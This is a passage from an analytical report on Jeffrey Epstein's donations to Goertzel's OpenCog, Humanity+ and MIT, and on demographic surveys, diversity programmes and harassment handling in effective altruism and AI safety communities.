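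Ignorance is a weaker excuse for Goertzel in 2015, when Epstein was back in the headlines. An assistant suspended Goertzel's funding "due to the current environment". Goertzel wrote back about "utterly idiotic negative publicity", and Epstein approved the transfer later that day, according to Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026). Goertzel also speculated that what had happened was between "reasonably mature people who mutually consented at the time". He quotes that email in his essay and says he still believed Epstein's story when he wrote the email.

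Goertzel's essay contains much that Bostrom's apology lacked. Goertzel explains how he made the mistake, says what he should have done and promises not to repeat it. He suggests that his moderate Asperger's may partly explain why he was slow to understand Epstein, but says this is not a moral excuse. He does not offer to give an equal sum to Epstein's victims, and he spends several paragraphs blaming the way society funds science. That complaint has some merit, since AGI was a marginal field and he had approached hundreds of possible donors.

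He has also had to answer much worse accusations from strangers online, who called him a paedophile by association and said he should not be allowed near schools. Two of his children attend schools on the island where he lives. Nothing in the reporting on his emails supports these accusations.

### The money that went through Humanity+

In an investigation for the South China Morning Post, Mycroft found that Epstein had committed at least $113,000 between 2010 and 2015 to OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AI project. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, the money went to Humanity+, the former World Transhumanist Association, which passed it to Novamente, a company Goertzel owned. This let Novamente act as the industry sponsor that Hong Kong's innovation fund required, and three projects at Hong Kong Polytechnic University received HK$8.9 million, about $1.14 million.

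The matching funds in Goertzel's list come to $100,000, close to Mycroft's figure. Goertzel told The Beachcomber that the government contributed about nine times as much as the private donor. At that rate, grants of $1.14 million would have required about $127,000 in matching funds, and Epstein's $113,000 would have covered almost 90% of that. Goertzel called the amounts "pretty trivial" compared with the tens of millions of dollars he has raised, but these projects might not have qualified for public money without them.

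Epstein got publicity in return. A press release among the published files, *Science Philanthropist, Jeffrey Epstein, Backs the First Free Thinking Robots*, promotes him as a funder of OpenCog and quotes him on the challenge of giving robots a nervous system. Goertzel recalls that Epstein was interested in the Ethiopian laboratory largely so he could announce that he was funding AI in Africa. Goertzel now calls this "reputation-washing".

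Some of the gifts had been public since 2019. That year the New York Times reported, in an article the Miami Herald carried, that an Epstein charity had given the transhumanist association $20,000 in 2011. Goertzel's list has only $10,000 for 2011, but in an email that year he asked Epstein for an "additional $10K", so he may have left out one of two payments. In 2019 he told the Times that the news about Epstein went "way beyond what I thought his misdoings and kinks were".

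In an undated statement, apparently from 2019, Humanity+ acknowledged receiving $100,000 in 2018 from Gratitude America, one of Epstein's foundations. It said that the donation did not carry his name, that it knew nothing of his alleged crimes, and that the money paid for research and education on beneficial AI. It added that Epstein's ideas about eugenics conflicted with transhumanism, which opposes coercion.

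Goertzel's list does not include the 2018 gift, perhaps because it did not go to his own projects. ProPublica's *Humanity Plus Inc* shows contributions of $213,813 in the year to June 2018 and $433,660 in the following year, so the gift made up either 47 or 23 per cent of the group's donations, depending on the year in which it was received.

Humanity+ may well not have recognised the foundation's name, but Goertzel, one of its leaders, had known since 2008 that Epstein had been in jail, and had already arranged for Epstein's money to pass through the group. The statement does not mention those earlier payments. It also says Epstein was never affiliated with any known transhumanist organisation, which is true of membership but leaves out years of donations. Goertzel was still the group's unpaid chairman in the year to June 2025.

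### MIT's review and its new rules

MIT had dealt with its own gifts from Epstein six years before the emails came out. In August 2019, shortly after Epstein died, MIT published a letter in which its president, Rafael Reif, apologised to Epstein's victims for MIT's part in raising his reputation. Reif promised that MIT would give a charity for victims of sexual abuse a sum equal to all of Epstein's donations. He also asked the provost to examine the gifts and review how MIT accepted money. Reif wrote that MIT had followed its usual processes but still made "a mistake of judgment".

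Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, had invited Epstein to the lab and visited several of his homes. In the MIT Media Lab's *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, he took full responsibility but said he had never seen any sign of Epstein's crimes. Physics World's *MIT Media Lab boss quits over Jeffrey Epstein links* reports that he resigned in September, after The New Yorker reported that he and a colleague had worked to keep Epstein's contributions anonymous.

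The law firm Goodwin Procter published its findings for MIT in January 2020, counting ten donations from Epstein worth $850,000. The first, $100,000 in 2002, supported Minsky, and the other nine came after Epstein's conviction. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so three vice-presidents who knew about his record approved the gifts under an informal arrangement. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that senior managers discussed the gifts at a meeting that Reif attended. MIT later set up a committee to review gifts that raise ethical or reputational concerns.

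The secrecy at MIT had one advantage over the publicity for OpenCog, since an anonymous donor can't easily use a gift to improve his image. But it also hid the gifts from students and staff who might have objected. A review committee avoids both problems, as long as someone refers the gift to it.

Small gifts may still escape scrutiny. In Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026), Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, says that before the Epstein affair almost nobody thought about a donor's reputation when offered money. Large universities often save their scrutiny for the biggest donors, he says, whereas Epstein frequently gave relatively small amounts. The size of a gift is a poor guide to the risk, because a donor who wants respectability can buy it cheaply from a poorly funded laboratory. Like the Future of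 Life Institute with its Swedish applicant, recipients could have found the problem with a brief search, and by 2017 the first sentence of a Wikipedia article was enough.

### Who acted, and how quickly

Summers resigned from OpenAI's board within a week of the release, so it is unclear what the company would have done if he had refused to leave. Harvard took about three months to announce his departure from the faculty. Professors have strong job protection, and a university that investigates before acting will be slower than a board member who decides to leave. MIT acted within weeks of Epstein's arrest in 2019, but this was more than a decade after his conviction and years after some of its senior managers had learned of the conviction.

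The two nonprofits that kept their leaders had less reason to act quickly than OpenAI, which could easily find another director with contacts in Washington. Bach directs his institute and sits on its board, and Goertzel chaired the board of Humanity+. Small organisations like these often depend on one well-known person, and the people who could remove that person may be friends or colleagues.

OpenAI gave no reason of its own for Summers's departure, while Harvard and MIT cited the connection to Epstein. That connection is a simpler reason to act on than an offensive opinion, because an institution can condemn helping a sex offender without deciding what its members may say about race or women. The two universities' decisions therefore set no clear precedent for someone who makes the same remarks to a person who is not a sex offender.

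## Efforts to widen the field, and who takes part

In the arguments over Hanson, Bostrom and Manifest, people on both sides predicted who would leave or stay away, based mostly on private messages and personal impressions. Surveys provide better evidence, although they miss most of the people who have left. The surveys show that effective altruism was mostly male and white before these disputes and still was in 2024.

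### Who answers the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, runs the EA Survey every year or two. Figures on gender go back to 2014, and comparable figures on ethnicity to 2017.

| Year | People who gave their gender | Men | Women | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | – |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | – |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% |
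| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% |

The share of women rose until 2018 and has since stayed between 26 and 30 per cent. The share of white respondents has fallen slowly. Asian respondents, the next largest group, made up 10.3 per cent in 2024.

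Nobody can check how well the respondents represent the movement, because its true composition is unknown. The survey probably reaches committed members more often than casual ones. Small changes can also come from how researchers count. In 2020, 83 per cent of respondents chose "White" but only 75.9 per cent chose it alone, a bigger difference than between any two consecutive surveys in the table. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss put that year's white share at 76.3 per cent, while the later table gives 78.0 per cent. They also regard 2017 as an outlier, so part of the fall since then may not be real.

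Much of the gender imbalance arises before anyone joins. In the discussion of *EA Survey 2022*, Moss cited another survey in which about three men had heard of effective altruism for every two women. If everyone who had heard of it joined, the movement would be about 60 per cent male, whereas 66 per cent of respondents in 2022 were male. By this rough estimate, about ten of the 16 percentage points above an even split come from who hears of the movement, and the rest from who joins, stays and answers surveys.

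### AI safety training and machine learning

Attendees at CEA's conferences are a more varied group than the survey's respondents. Labenz, Li and Nathan (2023) reported in *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022* that a third of attendees were women or non-binary and a third were people of colour. But 24 per cent were Asian and only 2 per cent were Black, and a reader complained that the combined category hides such differences. Li replied that attendees had described their ethnicity in their own words and assistants had sorted the answers, so finer categories would be less reliable.

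Some of the most detailed figures on who takes part in AI safety research come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with mentors in each round. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, an unsigned web page, gives the number of applicants by gender and how many met the mentors' standard.

| Round | Women among applicants | Women who met the standard | Men who met the standard |
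|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Over the four rounds combined, 7.8 per cent of women and 8.2 per cent of men met the standard, so the shortage of women among fellows comes almost entirely from who applies. In round 10, MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor's team with a central, partly blinded process. This made no visible difference to women's chances, though the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery* counts 2,210 applicants in round 10, but the breakdown by gender covers only 1,373 of them. Figures on race are even less complete.

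The subjects a programme teaches also affect who applies. Among 719 earlier MATS applicants, interest in studying the inner workings of AI models skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance most towards women.

Machine learning as a whole does not seem to be more balanced. The Canadian company Element AI estimated in 2019 that women were 18 per cent of authors at 21 leading AI conferences, and women were 13 per cent of respondents to the NIPS poll about the conference's name. Authors, attendees and applicants are different groups, and the figures are years apart. Still, machine learning has few links to the Extropians or effective altruism, and its gender gap has been at least as wide, so the statements described in earlier sections can't be the main cause of that gap.

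### Whether the controversies drove people away

Because of the surveys' timing, researchers can measure the effect of FTX's collapse without that of the Bostrom email, but they can't measure the email's effect without that of the collapse. FTX collapsed in early November 2022. Researchers asked 1,312 people about the collapse in a survey that closed on 1 January 2023, eight days before the date on Bostrom's apology. On a ten-point scale, respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower than they remembered it being before the collapse. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

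*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey of 398 people taken a year later. Average satisfaction had fallen slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77. By then the community had gone through the Bostrom email, the Future of Life Institute's withdrawn grant, a TIME report on sexual misconduct, accusations that a small organisation called Nonlinear had mistreated its employees, and the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman. More had also come out about FTX. No one can tell how much of the 0.2-point fall each event caused.

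Of the 304 people who explained in their own words why they were dissatisfied, 38 per cent mentioned diversity and inclusion, more than any other subject, and 19 per cent considered it very important, compared with 13 per cent for FTX. However, the diversity category combined complaints about racism and sexism with a wish for more women, more countries or a wider range of ages, and Moss and colleagues did not count mentions of Bostrom separately. They also recruited some participants through a forum post that advertised a survey on harassment, and those people were more likely to mention diversity.

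Women and non-binary people mentioned diversity more often than men did. Men were more likely to mention scandals, the leadership or the quality of the community's reasoning. There were too few non-white respondents for a reliable comparison by race.

Thirty-one per cent of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas, and 5.5 per cent had stopped going to events. The forum writer titotal pointed out that people who had left were unlikely to see the survey. Another user noticed that more people than before gave ratings between 3 and 5 but almost nobody now gave a 1, and suspected that the unhappiest members had left. Moss thought the numbers at the bottom of the scale were too small to support this.

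The full EA Survey of 2022 also closed before the email became public, so it can serve as a baseline for the 2024 survey. The number of respondents fell from 3,567 to 2,078. Among those who answered the questions on gender and race, the number of women fell by 47 per cent and men by 39 per cent, while the number of white people fell by 43 per cent and everyone else by 33 per cent. If racist statements had driven out large numbers of non-white members, one would expect non-white respondents to have fallen by more than white respondents. Women's share of respondents fell by more than chance would usually produce in random samples, but only to its 2020 level.

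The satisfaction gap between men and everyone else was also almost the same in 2024 as in the previous survey, with men giving an average of 7.24 and everyone else 6.88. White and non-white respondents did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how likely they thought they were to stay.

But most of the non-white respondents are not Black. If 2 per cent of the 2024 sample were Black, as at EA Global, that would be about 40 people. Satisfaction scores had a standard deviation of 1.73, so the margin of error on their average would be about 1.96 × 1.73 / √40, or 0.54 points. The survey might therefore have missed a drop in satisfaction among Black respondents, the group Bostrom had insulted, even if it was as large as the whole community's drop after FTX.

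One reader of the 2024 results suggested that left-wing members had quit over the scandals. The researchers could follow some people from one survey to the next. About 77 per cent of left-wing respondents from 2022 did not reappear in 2024, compared with 73 per cent of the centre-left, 74 per cent of centrists and more than 80 per cent of the few on the right. Of the left-wing respondents who did reappear, 27 per cent now called themselves centre-left. This suggests that the left's decline is due more to people changing their views than to an unusually high rate of departure.

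*EA Survey 2022* describes another way to detect departures, which is to compare people who joined in the same year across several surveys. Suppose 50 men and 50 women join in one year, and ten of the women and five of the men leave each year after that. After two years, 30 women and 40 men remain, so the share of women has dropped from 50 to 43 per cent. Sleegers and Moss looked for this pattern and found no consistent sign that women left faster than men, but their data end before the email.

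The effects of FTX and the email may not be separate. Moss suggested that FTX had weakened people's trust in the movement's leaders and made them more receptive to other complaints, some years old. If so, the email did more damage in January 2023 than it would have a year earlier, and part of that damage was due to both events.

### Workshops, mentoring and conferences

Two of the best-known programmes for widening participation in machine learning began when researchers noticed how few people like them were at conferences. Women in Machine Learning has held workshops since 2006, for most of that time alongside NeurIPS. Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI in 2017, after Gebru counted about six Black people among the thousands at the previous year's conference. Both groups give members a place to present their work and help them pay for travel. But Canada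 refused or delayed visas for many African researchers who wanted to attend the 2018 meeting in Montreal. Another major AI conference, ICLR, met in Rwanda in 2023.

Growing attendance at such workshops does not show how many participants would have entered the field anyway. A funder could find out by awarding travel grants by lottery among equally strong applicants, then comparing the careers of those who received grants with those who did not a few years later.

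Effective altruism has similar programmes on a smaller scale. CEA holds meetups at its conferences for women and non-binary people, people of colour and parents, and attendees often name them as highlights. One led to Magnify Mentoring, which supports people from under-represented groups. CEA also backs regional conferences, where people of colour made up about 80 per cent of attendees in Singapore and 75 per cent in Latin America in 2022. Many people who start at regional events later come to the main ones, but Labenz and colleagues expected fewer to do so in 2023 because there was less money for travel grants.

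CEA has a clearer result for its speakers. Since 2018 its events team has kept a spreadsheet of speakers' race and gender and has approached people from under-represented groups early. The share of speakers and hosts who were people of colour rose from 13 per cent in London in 2018 to 28 per cent across the 2022 conferences. The share who were women or non-binary barely changed, going from 41.5 to 43 per cent. Among those who gave talks on stage in 2022, it was 34.5 per cent. The team said it never invited anyone solely because of race or gender. A reader replied that no one suspected it of that, and that the real question was whether race or gender decided between equally good candidates.

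All attendees must accept a code of conduct that forbids sexual harassment, using the conference app to arrange dates, and "offensive, disruptive, or discriminatory actions or communication". The code covers a racist remark made at the event but not something a guest wrote years earlier, which was the issue in most of the disputes over speakers.

Women and non-binary attendees rated how welcome they felt at 4.46 on a five-point scale, and men at 4.56. Ratings did not differ significantly by race. Labenz and colleagues concluded that they did not have a major problem, but acknowledged that people who felt unwelcome might not come back. One attendee doubted the scale. They had given an earlier EA Global full marks because nobody was unkind, but after attending a cryptocurrency conference where strangers invited them to join their tables, they would have given it about a 3.

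### CEA's community health team

CEA also has a community health team, which takes reports of misconduct and advises organisers. In December 2022, a month before the Bostrom email became public, the team began to study how women, non-binary and trans people experienced the movement. Catherine, who had co-founded Magnify Mentoring before joining the team, wrote in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people* that two EA Forum posts by women had prompted the project. She added that the team might find that things were really bad, or that they were not so bad and needed no major changes.

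TIME's report appeared while this work was under way. Women told the magazine that the movement's maleness, its overlapping professional and personal ties and its polyamorous subculture had helped people excuse misconduct. The community health team replied that the article misrepresented how the team handled such cases.

The team conducted about 40 interviews, and at the end of 2023 Rethink Priorities ran a separate survey on harassment. Neither set of results appears to be public. These were the two projects most likely to show whether women were leaving because of how others treated them, so even a short summary would have been useful.

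In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Frances, a former CEA employee, describes a case in which the community health team could not help. She writes that in November 2024 a colleague sent managers a document about her that included a sexualised account of her rape, which had nothing to do with work. At least 11 of the organisation's roughly 50 people eventually had access to it. She contacted the team when she heard about the document, but understood that CEA told the team to stay out of a personnel matter. By her account, nobody took any protective action for nine months.

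She then made a formal complaint. An outside lawyer concluded that she had suffered harassment, but CEA still expected her to share an office with the man, and she resigned. After she appealed to the board, a second investigator found that the man's conduct was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The man left, and CEA paid her a settlement without asking for confidentiality, hired an experienced personnel manager and adopted a new policy. The chief executive sent her an apology that she considered genuine.

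### The lessons people drew

Frances thought the real problems at CEA were deference to senior staff and too much interest in whether the man had meant any harm, rather than a lack of policies. CEA had already rewritten its harassment rules after an earlier case, and the document's recipients included the people staff were supposed to report harassment to. She wrote that her own team had been very open with one another without anyone harassing a colleague. Her argument also applies to several of the responses to old statements, since a new rule only helps if someone is willing to enforce it against a friend or a manager.

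Others thought the community was blaming itself too much. *EA sexual harassment*, a forum post, compares cases handled by CEA's community health team with those at universities. The team handled about 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, and the post counts three to six of them as clearly involving sexual misconduct. In a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, three to six cases is a rate of 0.03 to 0.13 per cent a year. Formal investigations at Harvard, Stanford and MIT ran at about 0.09 to 0.17 per cent, and initial reports at 0.6 to 2 per cent. The post finds no evidence that effective altruism is unusually bad, and argues that people who propose broad cultural change should discuss its downsides.

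The comparison is weak because it depends on how many victims come forward. A student knows which office to contact, whereas a member of a loose movement may tell an employer, a friend or nobody. The author gave the example of Durham University, which made it easier to report sexual assault and then had one of the highest reported rates in Britain. A low count can therefore mean either that few incidents occur or that few people trust the system. A survey of Scott Alexander's readers avoids this problem. In it, 18 per cent of women in effective altruism said they had experienced sexual harassment at work at some point, compared with 20 per cent of other women. The person who cited these figures did not think they settled the question.

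An events organiser replied that averages were the wrong standard. She said that if 8 per cent of people at her events experienced harassment and the usual figure was 10 per cent, she would mention the comparison to her manager but spend the rest of the report on how to reduce harassment. She noted that effective altruists do not treat other people's lower giving as an excuse not to give to charity. This is a good argument about goals, but the average still matters for choosing methods, because a community can copy what has worked elsewhere if its problem is ordinary but has to find the cause first if it is unusual.

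Geoffrey Miller, who had defended open discussion after the Bostrom email, thought field-builders were worrying about the wrong kind of diversity. In 2022, 77 per cent of EA Survey respondents were on the left and 3 per cent on the right. If a racial or gender gap were that wide, he argued, many people would treat it as evidence of discrimination. Another commenter replied that a group can stay lopsided without any discrimination, because newcomers look for people like themselves. That reasoning applies equally to women and Black people, and it is an argument for actively recruiting them as well as people on the right.

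Field-builders have little evidence on whether diversity programmes or public condemnations drive people away, as some of Bostrom's defenders feared. In the survey at the end of 2023, 1.9 per cent of those who explained their dissatisfaction, about six people, objected to too much focus on diversity. Moss and colleagues warned that the results might differ if they asked about this directly. Moss has suggested showing people different descriptions of effective altruism, such as accounts of a conference with more or less varied attendees, and measuring how many want to learn more. Researchers could test a condemnation like CEA's in the same way, by showing it to a random half of participants and comparing the answers of Black readers, women and people who value open debate.
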